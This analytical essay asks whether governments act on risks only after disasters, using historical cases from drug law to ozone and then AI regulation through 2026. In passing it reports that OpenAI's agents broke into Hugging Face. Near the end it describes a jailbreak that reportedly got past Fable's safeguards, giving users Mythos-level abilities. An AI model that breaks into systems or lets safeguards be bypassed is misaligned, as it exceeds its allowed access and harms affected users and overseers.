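Gasper and Reeves (2011) found that voters in elections for president and governor from 1970 to 2006 punished incumbents for severe weather damage, but responded far more strongly to how officials handled it. Prevention may also win votes if it is visible enough. In the late 1990s, the federal emergency agency gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters with local businesses. Healy and Malhotra report that the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9% better in 2000, relative to 1996, in the counties that received grants than elsewhere. They call this only suggestive, because other differences between the counties could explain it.

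Healy and Malhotra found that relief spending in the average county rose with disaster damage, but preparedness spending did not reliably show a measurable increase. This suggests that a small disaster may not lead to better protection against a large one. Their method could have missed a nationwide response, however, because it removed changes common to the whole country in a given year. They think exceptionally prominent disasters are different. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, Californians approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control with 64% of the vote. Experts had warned about California's levees before the hurricane, but their warnings had not led to action on that scale.

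### How a problem reaches the agenda

Even a government that takes a forecast seriously has many other problems to deal with. The political scientist John Kingdon studied how officials in Washington choose among them, mainly by interviewing people who worked on health and transport policy. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he describes three "streams" that develop largely independently.

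- Problems are conditions that officials have come to think they should do something about. They notice them through statistics, crises and complaints about existing programmes.
- Proposals circulate among specialists, who revise them for years and drop those that look unworkable or too expensive.
- Politics includes elections, changes of government, pressure from organised groups and the national mood.

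A policy window opens when a change in the problems or the politics gives a proposal a chance of passing. Its advocates then have to connect the three streams (problems, proposals and politics) before the window closes. A disaster can suddenly make a problem urgent, but it can't produce a workable proposal or a majority. On Kingdon's account, a country that suffers an AI disaster with no draft law ready might pass nothing, or pass whatever proposal is available.

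Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for one source of attention, which could be a disaster, a powerful symbol or a policymaker's personal experience. Birkland (2018) considers this too broad, and notes that later researchers mostly kept the narrower idea of a sudden event that draws attention away from everything else. In his definition, the event is sudden and fairly rare, it affects a particular place or group, and the public and policymakers learn of it at about the same time. It must also do harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm in future, so a near miss can qualify even if it kills no one. A danger that grows through many small product releases fits this definition poorly, because there is no single day when people learn of it.

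Birkland calls events that meet these criteria "potential focusing events" because nobody can know in advance whether they will change anything. The word "potential" prevents a circular argument. If researchers counted only disasters that changed policy as focusing events, then focusing events would change policy by definition.

Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to find out which disasters matter. He explains the differences by who is ready to use the event, as well as by the damage. His lecture slides compare testimony at congressional hearings on earthquakes and hurricanes. When witnesses discussed a particular earthquake, they talked mostly about relief, but at other times they talked mostly about the federal programme for reducing earthquake damage. Witnesses at the hurricane hearings talked mostly about relief whether or not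 they were discussing a particular storm. Earthquakes had an organised community of scientists and engineers who kept arguing for prevention between disasters, and hurricanes had much less of one.

People can see the harm from an oil spill more clearly than the harm from a nuclear accident. After a spill, environmental groups can show oil-covered birds and beaches, and even the company responsible can hardly defend the damage. The accident at Three Mile Island left little to photograph, and supporters and opponents of nuclear power were already organised. Opponents could point to the melted core, and supporters to the containment building, which had held. An AI accident could easily be as ambiguous. People already disagree in this way about whether the Hugging Face break-in showed dangerous AI or careless engineers.

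*Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) finds that most focusing events change which issues dominate the agenda in their field. But an issue can dominate hearings for a year without leading to a law.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), explain why policy tends to stay the same for decades and then change quickly. In quiet times, a small circle of officials, legislators and companies controls a subject. A favourable public image, such as that of nuclear power as cheap, modern energy, protects their control. Critics who damage that image can attract new participants and take the dispute to courts, state governments or other committees. Each success draws in more critics, so change speeds up. Baumgartner and Jones call this pattern punctuated equilibrium, a term they borrowed from evolutionary biology.

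A disaster can start this process, but Baumgartner and Jones do not require one. In their account of American nuclear power, the industry's image and political protection had collapsed before Three Mile Island. The theory is better at explaining why changes are large than at predicting when they will come. If American AI policy had seemed stable in a given year, the theory would not have shown whether it would change suddenly the next year.

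### Why an industry can block a rule

An industry can keep its influence over policy because the people who would gain from a rule have less reason to fight for it than the companies that would pay. The economist Mancur Olson explained this logic in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a safety rule would cost five AI companies $400 million a year each and benefit 340 million Americans by a total of $10 billion a year. The benefits are five times the costs, but each person gains only about $29 a year. A company has good reason to spend millions on lobbyists, while few citizens would give up an afternoon for $29, especially since they would also benefit if other people did the work.

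James Q. Wilson used this distinction to classify regulation in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980). When costs fall on a few and benefits are spread among many, he thought a rule could pass only if somebody skilled mobilised the public, often by exploiting a scandal or crisis. A disaster helps by bringing victims, journalists and ordinary voters into a dispute previously confined to lobbyists and specialists, so a legislator who sides with the industry risks losing votes. Companies know this, and Birkland finds that groups often try to contain an issue after a focusing event while their opponents try to expand it.

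Wilson's own examples count against the strong claim. Many of the laws he was trying to explain passed despite concentrated opposition, and an advocate can mobilise the public with research or a lawsuit as well as with a disaster. The argument also assumes that companies will unite against a rule, which AI companies may not do if Russell is right that their executives want to "disarm" but can't do it alone. Each company could still oppose any rule that would cost it more than its rivals.

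### Windows without disasters, and disasters without windows

These theories explain why a disaster makes action more likely, but none of them implies that governments act only after one. Kingdon's policy windows also open when an election brings in a new government, when a law comes up for renewal, or when a statistic changes sharply. For AI, such a statistic might be a test result showing that a model can do something dangerous. Healy and Malhotra find that voters don't reward preparedness, yet the federal government spent $195 million a year on it, which they estimate was too little.

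A disaster may also have no effect, or only a temporary one. Anthony Downs described how public attention fades in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). For some time, only specialists notice a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people become enthusiastic about solving the problem. They gradually realise that a solution would be expensive or require sacrifices, and their interest declines until another problem replaces this one.

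New Orleans seems to have gone through this cycle quickly. In late 2006, 30% of residents named repairing the levees and pumps as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters named flood protection as their top concern. The questions differed, so the real decline was smaller than these figures suggest, but hardly small enough to change the conclusion. Healy and Malhotra also describe how the federal government began a large levee programme for New Orleans after Hurricane Betsy in 1965. It planned to finish in 1978 but postponed the date to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was incomplete when Katrina struck in 2005.

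Downs thought the burst of attention had lasting effects, because agencies and programmes created at its height usually survive the loss of interest. A disaster's lasting effect on AI policy would then depend on whether a government set up a permanent institution in the first months. If the government only promised to act, it could drop the promise once public concern faded.

Disasters can make safety laws much more likely even if most such laws pass without one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that disasters occur in 3% of years, and that a government has a 40% chance of passing a serious safety law in a year with a disaster and a 5% chance in any other year. A law is then eight times as likely in a disaster year. But the chance that a given year brings both a disaster and a law is 0.03 × 0.40, or 1.2%, while the chance that it brings a law without a disaster is 0.97 × 0.05, or about 4.9%.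 About four out of five laws would therefore pass in years without a disaster.

The availability heuristic can also mislead people about when governments act. A shipwreck followed by a famous safety law is easier to remember than a law that passed after years of committee work and prevented a disaster, because the second law has no dramatic event attached to it. Someone who tests the claim that governments act only after disasters by recalling examples will therefore tend to find it confirmed.

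### When waiting is reasonable

For many hazards, waiting for a disaster is sensible because a government learns which fears were justified and can correct its mistakes. If it instead regulated every product somebody feared, it would impose heavy costs, often to prevent harms that would never have occurred.

This works only if the mistakes can be corrected. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new technology does $100 billion of damage a year. A rule costing $5 billion a year would prevent all of the damage, but nobody would learn whether the danger was real while the rule was in force. Over 20 years, ignoring interest, the expected costs are as follows.

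| | Rule from the start | Wait for harm, then act |
|---|---|---|
| The rule stops the damage after one year | $100 billion | $19.5 billion |
| The damage is permanent once it begins | $100 billion | $200 billion |

In the first row, the government that waits has a 10% chance of paying $100 billion for one bad year and then $5 billion a year for the other 19. In the second, it has the same 10% chance of losing $100 billion a year for all 20 years, because the rule comes too late. The probability of harm and the quality of the forecast are the same in both rows, but the better policy differs.

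Wiener reaches the same conclusion about rare catastrophes. He considers the inability to learn from experience, rather than uncertainty alone, the best argument for precaution. Governments face uncertainty about nearly every new product and usually manage it by trial and error. Extinction would leave no one to try again, and after a permanent loss of control over AI, people could no longer apply what they had learned.

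Precaution can also cause irreversible harm. Bates gives the example of a pandemic that AI research could have stopped if governments had not slowed that research. Wiener warns that badly chosen precautions can create catastrophic risks, so a government has to consider which of its possible mistakes it could still correct.

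## What the history of regulation shows

Many safety laws followed disasters, but a list of them is weak evidence that governments wait for disasters before acting, because it leaves out the disasters that led to no law and the laws that passed without a disaster. Suppose a historian finds ten safety laws, each passed within two years of a different disaster. If there were only 12 disasters in the period, a law followed most of them, which suggests that disasters prompt laws. If there were 200, a law followed only 5% of them. If governments also passed such laws in 5% of comparable two-year periods without a disaster, then disasters did not make the laws more likely.

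The word "crisis" can also be defined so broadly, even to include a novel, that almost every law follows one. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), an article about the American drug law of 1938, describes the view that regulation follows crises as common among scholars. Their examples of crises include the gas leak at Bhopal in India, but also Ralph Nader's report on car safety and Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, which helped the first federal food and drug law pass in 1906.

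A fair test has to establish, for each danger, whether there was a visible disaster and whether binding action followed. Here, a visible disaster is an event that kills or injures many people and makes headlines. Binding action is a law, a treaty or a condition on public money meant to prevent or limit a repeat. After a disaster, such action counts only if it comes within three years.

| | Binding action | Little or no binding action |
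|---|---|---|
| Visible disaster | Elixir sulfanilamide, 1937 (US drug law of 1938); thalidomide, 1961 (US drug amendments of 1962); Chernobyl, 1986 (two accident conventions the same year) | Sandy Hook shooting, 2012 (failed Senate vote of 2013); COVID-19, 2020 (pandemic agreement only in 2025) |
| No visible disaster | Ozone (US aerosol ban of 1978, Montreal Protocol of 1987); recombinant DNA (US guidelines of 1976); asteroids (US surveys from 1998) | Dangers that governments left alone, most of them forgotten |

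These cases are not a random sample, so the number in each cell doesn't show how often that outcome occurs. They can still disprove a claim that something never happens, and comparing them may show why some proposals pass. The bottom right cell is almost impossible to fill fairly, because nobody keeps a record of warnings that governments ignored and that came to nothing. Some of the dangers in the top row also spent years in the bottom right cell first. For example, a bill to replace the 1906 drug law had been before the US Congress since 1933, four years before the disaster that led to its passage.

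### Disasters that led to laws

In September 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began shipping a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early drug against bacterial infections. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company had checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) reports that the mixture killed more than 100 people in 15 states. *Elixirs, diluents*, a history of the case, puts the number at 105, and The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* reports that 34 of them were children. USP, which sets American standards for medicines, gives 107.

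No law prohibited selling an untested poison as medicine. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the product only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it didn't. Almost all of the agency's 239 inspectors and chemists searched for it and, with help from local officials, recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons.

By then, Ballentine writes, supporters and opponents of the reform bill had settled most of their arguments, but Congress had stalled. President Roosevelt signed the law on 25 June 1938, nine months after the first shipments. The deaths changed the law's content as well as its timing. According to FDA's *Part II*, the public outcry reshaped the drug provisions, and companies now had to show the agency that a new drug was safe before selling it.

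Earlier harm from other products had not been enough to change the law. A weight-loss drug, dinitrophenol, had killed and blinded people, and a tonic containing radium had slowly killed some of those who drank it. The FDA had even exhibited dangerous and fraudulent products, all of them legal, in a display that a reporter called the American Chamber of Horrors. Deaths alone therefore do not explain the law that followed the elixir. The elixir probably had more effect because it killed many people, a third of them children, within a few weeks, and investigators could trace every death to one product.

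The next big change to American drug law came after a disaster that happened mostly abroad. Thalidomide was a sedative that doctors in dozens of countries also gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. In November 1961 the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz reported that he suspected it of causing severe malformations. *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* puts the number of affected babies at more than 10,000 worldwide. In the United States, Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had refused to approve the drug because there was too little evidence that it was safe. Its American distributor had still given doctors more than 2.5 million tablets to try on patients, and 17 affected babies were born in the country.

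Once again, Congress already had a bill. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings since 1959, and FDA historians say high drug prices prompted them. In July 1962, with his bill losing momentum, he alerted the press to thalidomide. The story caused an outcry, and President Kennedy signed the amendments on 10 October.

The new law fitted the disaster rather badly. FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* records that Kefauver's price controls had been dropped, and the law's best-known requirement was proof that a drug works. Thalidomide did work as a sedative, but it was unsafe, and the 1938 law already covered safety. Peltzman (1973) points out that the older law had kept the drug off the American market, yet he doubts that Congress would have passed the effectiveness rules without the disaster. Some of the other changes addressed safety more directly. Companies could no longer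 start selling a drug just because 60 days had passed without FDA action, and they had to report harmful side effects promptly.

Whether the law did more good than harm is still disputed. A later review found that about a third of the drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 were ineffective, but the number of new drugs approved each year fell from 46.2 to 15.7 in the decade after the law. Critics at the Cato Institute (2024) say they know of no published study showing that drugs are safer now than in the thalidomide era. The disaster led to the law's passage, but Kefauver had already prepared most of what it contained.

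The case that people in AI cite most often is the reactor explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986. About 30 people died within three months. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) cites a World Health Organization estimate of about 9,000 later cancer deaths, but other researchers dispute that figure. Moscow admitted the accident only after workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout two days later.

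On 26 September, five months after the explosion, governments adopted two treaties through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). One requires a country to quickly notify others of an accident that could spread radiation across borders, and the other sets out how countries help each other after an accident. The IAEA had issued voluntary guidelines on both subjects in the previous two years, which gave its lawyers text to work from. The Soviet Union was already a member, so governments did not have to agree on a new forum for the talks.

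Neither treaty regulates how countries build or run reactors. The Convention on Nuclear Safety does, but it was not adopted until 1994, eight years after the accident. It relies on national reports and mutual review and has no penalties. Chernobyl quickly led to an international duty to warn of accidents, which falls well short of the regulation that Russell's unnamed AI executive expects from such a disaster.

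National governments went further. Italy closed all of its nuclear power stations after a referendum in 1987. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl. The international response was only a voluntary action plan, but Germany decided to shut down all of its reactors. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which did no harm abroad, American regulators tightened their rules. However, AI Impacts notes that those rules were already getting stricter and that power companies had already cancelled many planned plants.

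### Disasters that led to little

On 14 December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Newtown, Connecticut. The main proposal that reached the US Senate was a modest extension of background checks. Licensed dealers already had to run them on anyone who bought a gun, and the bill would have also required them for sales at gun shows and over the internet. In polls, around 90% of the public supported the change. On 17 April 2013 the Senate voted 54 to 46 for the bill, six votes short of the 60 it needed.

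The bill failed despite horror at the shooting, public support and a finished proposal. Its opponents were a minority, but they cared more about the issue than most supporters did, and the Senate's rules let them block it. The three-year limit affects this case too. Congress passed a narrower gun law in June 2022, weeks after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas. With a ten-year limit, Sandy Hook could count as a contributing cause of that law.

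Individual states were more active. Poliquin, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, and his colleagues collected more than 20,000 gun bills and nearly 3,200 gun laws from the 50 states between 1990 and 2014. They compared states before and after a mass shooting with states that hadn't had one, a comparison that a list of famous laws lacks. State legislatures considered 15% more gun bills in the year after a mass shooting, and deadlier shootings had larger effects. But more legislative activity after a disaster doesn't necessarily mean more protection. Fewer than one bill in six became law over the whole period, and states also respond by loosening their gun laws, according to an earlier version of the article in The Conversation.

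COVID-19 was a much larger disaster, killing about 20 million people by the figure Russell uses. Members of the World Health Organization agreed in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic treaty, and adopted one in May 2025, more than five years after the outbreak began. It covers the sharing of vaccines and other medical supplies, among other things, but gives nobody the power to enforce its terms. The United States stayed out. Negotiators struggled most over pathogen samples, because countries that provide them want a share of the vaccines that companies make from them. They left the details to an annex, and countries could not sign the agreement until the annex was settled.

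A lack of preparedness was at most part of the problem with the response to COVID-19. The World Health Organization already existed, its experts knew the subject, and earlier outbreaks had exposed many of the gaps. SARS in 2003 led to stronger international rules in 2005 on reporting outbreaks, but Ebola in 2014 led to no new treaty. In 2020 governments disagreed about where the virus had come from, and the United States and China blamed each other. Rich countries then bought up vaccines for their own citizens first. AI Impacts also records that the theory that the virus leaked from a laboratory led to some efforts to ban the riskiest virus research, but to no significant change in policy.

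The best attempt to get beyond hand-picked cases is a study of natural hazards. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, studied 85 countries that had joined an international plan for reducing disaster losses. Each government rated its own progress from 1 to 5 on 22 goals, such as early warning systems. The researchers compared the change in these ratings between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015 with the disasters each country had suffered in the first period. They measured those disasters against the country's own past, because a flood that is ordinary in one country could be extraordinary in another.

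Countries that had been through an unusually bad period did not improve more than others, which suggests that disasters did not drive reform. The link between disasters and policy was very weak and slightly negative, whether the researchers counted events, deaths, people affected or economic losses. Japan's losses in the first period, which included the 2011 tsunami, were 3.4 times its long-run average, and it reported no change. Chile's were 5.5 times its average, and it reported the second-largest improvement of any country. The largest was in Swaziland (now Eswatini), where disasters had affected fewer people than usual.

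These figures also illustrate the selection problem. About three-quarters of the countries reported some improvement, so a writer who picked one that had just suffered a disaster would probably find better policy afterwards and could easily credit the disaster. But countries with quieter years improved at least as much.

The study is limited because governments rated their own work, and Japan may have had little room to improve a system that was already very good. Most of the disasters were also of a familiar kind, so the results may not apply to an event that reveals a danger nobody had taken seriously. The results are still evidence against the idea that more damage reliably produces more reform.

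A disaster can make prevention harder as well as easier. In a model of climate policy by Galanis et al. (2026), a disaster leads people to expect more disasters and demand action, but it also destroys wealth and leaves the government with a bill for rebuilding, and either effect can be stronger. Galanis et al. also cite recent studies in which disasters had small or insignificant effects on policies to cut emissions. The same tension would apply to an AI disaster only if it did great economic damage, as in Geoffrey Hinton's example of a week without the global payment system.

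### Ozone

The ozone layer is the most important counterexample, because governments limited a profitable industry's products over a danger that scientists had first found by calculation. In 1974, before anyone had measured any loss of ozone, the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland published a theory about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then in most refrigerators and spray cans. CFCs are so stable that they drift unchanged into the upper atmosphere, where strong sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light, a cause of skin cancer.

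The industry fought back, and one critic called the theory "a science fiction tale", according to the Church Times. But in 1978 US regulators banned CFCs from nearly all spray cans, which had accounted for roughly half of American CFC use. Other gases and simple pumps could replace them cheaply, and many shoppers had already switched. The ban came seven years before anyone reported a hole in the ozone layer, so it is the clearest case in the table of a government restricting an industry because of a forecast.

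The next steps were slower. According to the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) history of the treaties, estimates of the likely damage rose and fell from year to year, and opponents used this to cast doubt on the whole theory. Britain, France and West Germany protected their chemical companies, and American support stalled in the early 1980s.

Governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer on 22 March 1985 (UNEP, 1985). Twenty countries signed at the time, though some histories say 28, which probably includes later signatures. That May, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that they had discovered severe ozone loss over Antarctica. They had submitted the paper the previous December, so a few scientists already knew about the loss when governments adopted the convention, but the public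 did not.

People often reverse the order of these events. The Multilateral Fund, which pays for poorer countries to give up ozone-destroying chemicals, places the discovery of the ozone hole before the convention and presents the convention as a response to it. AI Impacts also lists the convention among the results of the ozone hole. Even specialists can mistake early action for a reaction, which is another reason to distrust lists made from memory.

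The convention was weak, though. It set out principles and research plans but, according to another UNEP page, did not oblige anyone to control CFCs. The Montreal Protocol of 16 September 1987 did, requiring countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. The ozone hole had been in the news for two years when the protocol was agreed, and historians and participants disagree about how much it influenced the agreement.

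On one reading, the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole was decisive. During eleven years of theory about ozone loss, governments had adopted only partial bans and a treaty that set no limits. They agreed to real cuts within two years of seeing a frightening picture of the Antarctic. A hole is easier to imagine than a 7% decline over a century. The Church Times credits the discovery with reviving public interest, and Earth Magazine's *Benchmarks* describes leaders and scientists acting quickly in response.

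On the other reading, the negotiators were already working toward a protocol. Earth Magazine also reports that a resolution adopted at Vienna had authorized UNEP to start talks on one, aiming for a conference in 1987, which took place on schedule. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later insisted that the protocol was based on the theory, not the hole. Scientists were still arguing about whether CFCs, unusual winds or solar activity had caused the hole, and the aircraft measurements that pointed clearly to CFCs became public two weeks after the signing. DuPont, the largest producer, had also come out for international limits in 1986 and said it could have substitutes in about five years if there was a market for them.

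The schedule and the state of the science make it hard to believe that the ozone hole created the Montreal Protocol. The hole probably made the politics easier. Its clearest effect came in 1990, when governments agreed to end production of the main CFCs after scientists had established what caused the hole. The hole was less a disaster than visible evidence that the predicted process was under way. Whether or not it prompted the protocol, governments acted before anyone could point to large numbers of victims.

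### Gene splicing and asteroids

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another, to make what they called recombinant DNA. Some feared that a common gut bacterium carrying toxin genes, or genes from a tumour-causing virus, could escape from a laboratory and spread. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the most worrying experiments, and as far as anyone knows, they did.

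About 140 people, most of them biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar in California to decide how to resume the experiments. They sorted these by estimated danger and matched each class to precautions, from ordinary laboratory hygiene to sealed rooms. For the riskier work, they also proposed using bacteria weakened so that they could not survive outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's biomedical research, turned this approach into guidelines in June 1976, although nobody had fallen ill from the experiments.

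The guidelines bound any institution that wanted NIH money, but not private companies, which followed them voluntarily. Congress considered more than a dozen bills to extend the rules to everyone and passed none. Over the following years the NIH relaxed the guidelines as experience suggested that most of the experiments were harmless. The guidelines count as binding action before a disaster, but the NIH imposed them by attaching conditions to its grants.

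Scientists can calculate reliable odds for asteroid impacts, and no impact has caused mass deaths in recorded history. In 1980 researchers proposed that an asteroid had killed off the dinosaurs. In 1989 astronomers noticed one that had already flown past the Earth at less than twice the distance of the Moon. Congress then asked NASA to study the problem, and a 1992 report proposed a network of telescopes to find every large object whose orbit comes near the Earth's, but the plan received little funding.

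In July 1994 more than 20 fragments of a comet, Shoemaker–Levy 9, struck Jupiter and left dark scars, some as wide as the Earth. That same week, a committee of the House of Representatives told NASA to plan a ten-year catalogue of the large objects near Earth. In 1998 NASA set a goal of finding 90% of those more than a kilometre across within a decade, and it reached that goal by about 2011. A 2005 law extended the search to objects at least 140 metres across, with a deadline of the end of 2020. NASA had found fewer than half of them by then.

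The comet hit another planet, so the surveys began without a disaster on Earth. But a forecast alone had not been enough to start them. Astronomers had published the plan two years earlier, and it went ahead only once people could watch an impact through telescopes. As with the ozone hole, a harmless demonstration helped prompt action that, under the strong claim, only a catastrophe can prompt.

### What separates the cases

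The table compares the measures on five points that could explain why some passed and others did not.

| Measure | Proposal beforehand | Cost to those affected | Substitute | Measurable sign of danger | Who had to agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug law, 1938 | bill since 1933 | moderate | tested drugs | deaths from one product | Congress and president |
| Drug amendments, 1962 | hearings since 1959 | high | tested drugs | birth defects | Congress and president |
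| Accident conventions, 1986 | voluntary guidelines | low | not needed | radiation across borders | many governments, through one agency |
| Gun background checks, 2013 (failed) | finished bill | low, but with determined opponents | not needed | deaths | 60 of 100 senators |
| Pandemic agreement, 2025 | partial | high for vaccine makers and rich countries | none | deaths, but a disputed cause | well over 100 governments |
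| Aerosol ban, 1978 | yes | low | pumps, other gases | none yet | US regulators |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | talks under way | moderate | in development | CFC output, ozone levels | mainly the producer countries |
| DNA guidelines, 1976 | yes | low | weakened bacteria, safer laboratories | none | one funding agency |
| Asteroid surveys, 1998 | report of 1992 | almost none | not needed | known orbits | Congress and NASA |

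Many explanations could fit nine cases and five features, so the patterns are suggestions at best. A ready proposal is the feature that comes closest to being necessary. Every measure that passed quickly had a draft, a set of guidelines or a finished report behind it, but the gun vote shows that a ready proposal is not sufficient.

Governments seem to need a disaster more when a measure is costly to those it affects. The spray can ban, the DNA guidelines and the asteroid surveys placed little burden on anyone with the power to resist, and all three went ahead without deaths to prompt them. The amendments of 1962 imposed large costs on a powerful industry and passed only after thousands of children had been born with malformations. After Chernobyl, governmentseagreed within five months to promises that required little of them, but took eight years to agree on a reactor safety treaty. The main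 exception is the Montreal Protocol, which was fairly costly and went ahead without victims, but the largest company had begun to see a market in the replacements.

Substitutes matter because they reduce what people lose under a ban. People who gave up CFC spray cans still had deodorant. Biologists who followed the Asilomar rules could still do nearly all of their experiments, sometimes after a delay. But countries had no substitute for getting a vaccine first.

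Measurable signs help officials see a danger growing and check whether others are keeping their promises. Inspectors could compare figures for CFC production and trade, and scientists could track the ozone layer itself. The DNA guidelines had no such sign, but one was less necessary because the NIH could stop funding researchers who broke them.

The number of people who must agree may be the most underrated factor. One agency could bind American biologists through its grants. A few producer countries could agree on limits for most of the world's CFC use and let others join later. The gun bill had majority support but failed because 41 senators could block it. The pandemic agreement had to satisfy governments with opposing interests in the same vaccines.

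### The strong and weak claims

The strong claim, that governments act only after a disaster, is false as a general rule. The United States restricted spray cans and gene splicing before either had any known victims, and the Montreal Protocol did the same for CFCs internationally. A 1967 treaty banned nuclear weapons from orbit before any country had stationed them there. But the strong claim was originally about AI, and these cases can't refute that version. They do show that governments can act on forecasts, so anyone who expects them not to do so for AI has to explain what makes AI different.

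The weak claim holds up better, though less well than its supporters assume. The legislature failed to pass a bill after four years of argument, then passed nearly the same bill nine months after the elixir disaster. Poliquin's comparison of states also supports the claim, while the 85-country study either points the other way or is inconclusive. These results are compatible if rare, shocking events help nearly finished proposals pass, while ordinary disasters mostly lead to repairs. Nobody has tested that directly, because there have been too few shocking events.

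Some of the counterexamples are poor guides to AI. Asteroids are the worst, because no company makes money from them, nobody disputes the physics, and the telescopes cost a few million dollars a year. The aerosol ban affected a minor convenience. AI companies, by contrast, sell products that their customers and governments see as central to wealth and military strength.

Recombinant DNA looks like a closer parallel to AI, because researchers raised the alarm about their own work and the danger was hypothetical. But most of those biologists worked at universities on public grants, and the commercial industry had hardly begun. Congress tried to extend the DNA rules to companies but failed. AI's leading developers are private companies with investors to satisfy, so no government agency can bind them by threatening to withhold a grant.

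The Montreal Protocol is the most useful comparison. It dealt with a worldwide danger predicted by theory, a small number of powerful producers, and governments reluctant to put their own companies at a disadvantage. All of this applies to AI. But the ozone case also had an agreed measure of the danger, a long-established theory that instruments could confirm, and a replacement that the producers could sell instead, and AI has none of these. A safer kind of AI that was nearly as capable would be such a replacement, and it would probably do more to bring about an agreement than another warning.

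These comparisons may all be too pessimistic. Few of the officials who dealt with drugs, guns or spray cans feared for their own lives, so they could wait for public anger before acting. Officials who believed that AI might kill them and their families might treat it more like an enemy's weapons programme, which governments prepare for without waiting for the first attack. The United States began building an atomic bomb before anyone had set one off, largely because it feared that Germany would build one first. It acted on a forecast, but it did so by racing to build the weapon, and a government that fears a rival's AI could do the same.

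## What governments have done about AI so far

The strong claim is about AI, so what governments have done about AI is a fairer test of it than what they did about ozone or gene splicing. By early December 2026, no AI event was known to have killed large numbers of people, so any serious, binding measure that a government had adopted by then because of catastrophic risk counts against the strong claim. The weak claim is harder to check without an AI disaster to compare with.

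### Laws that came before any serious incident

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 was the first big political shock from AI. Within months, millions of people had seen for themselves what a language model could do, and AI moved up the political agenda although no disaster had occurred.

The clearest legal effect was in the European Union. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, mainly to control particular uses of AI, such as hiring and policing. Governments began to discuss general-purpose models in 2022, and after ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament pressed for duties on the companies that build them. The final law, in force since August 2024, requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks and to report serious incidents. The risks listed in its preamble include help with chemical and biological weapons and problems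 in keeping AI under human control.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A company with sales of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

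In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a strict bill on catastrophic harm from AI, saying it would burden even the most basic uses of large AI systems. He signed a milder bill, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish how they reduce the risk of incidents that kill dozens of people or cause more than $1 billion of damage, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *California, New York Could Become First States to Enact Laws*. No AI system had caused such an incident, so legislators were responding to a prediction.

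SB 53 requires much less than the bill Newsom vetoed. Albergotti (2025) called it a "more modest step" in *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks*. Anthropic supported it, saying it would formalise what the leading companies already did, but other AI companies opposed it as the start of heavier regulation. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. The Progressive's *An AI Threat Looms, and We Are Not Prepared* (2026), an opinion article, objects that companies have 15 days to report a catastrophe and that no state body has the power to act on it.

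New York passed a similar law, and Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. The Illinois law is weaker evidence that governments act before a disaster, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that same month.

### An export ban on two AI models

The most forceful US measure so far was an order on 12 June 2026 that required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order lasted 18 days and also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer to be sure of complying, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, which Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called unprecedented.

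The government cited national security, but its letter gave no details. Mythos is unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, and Fable is a version for the general public with extra safeguards. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around those safeguards. According to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026), Amazon had found the jailbreak, and the government believed it gave Fable users the abilities of Mythos.

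Anthropic disputed this. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. It also said governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Outsiders know the technical case for the order mainly through Anthropic, which disputes it, so they can't judge how serious the danger was.

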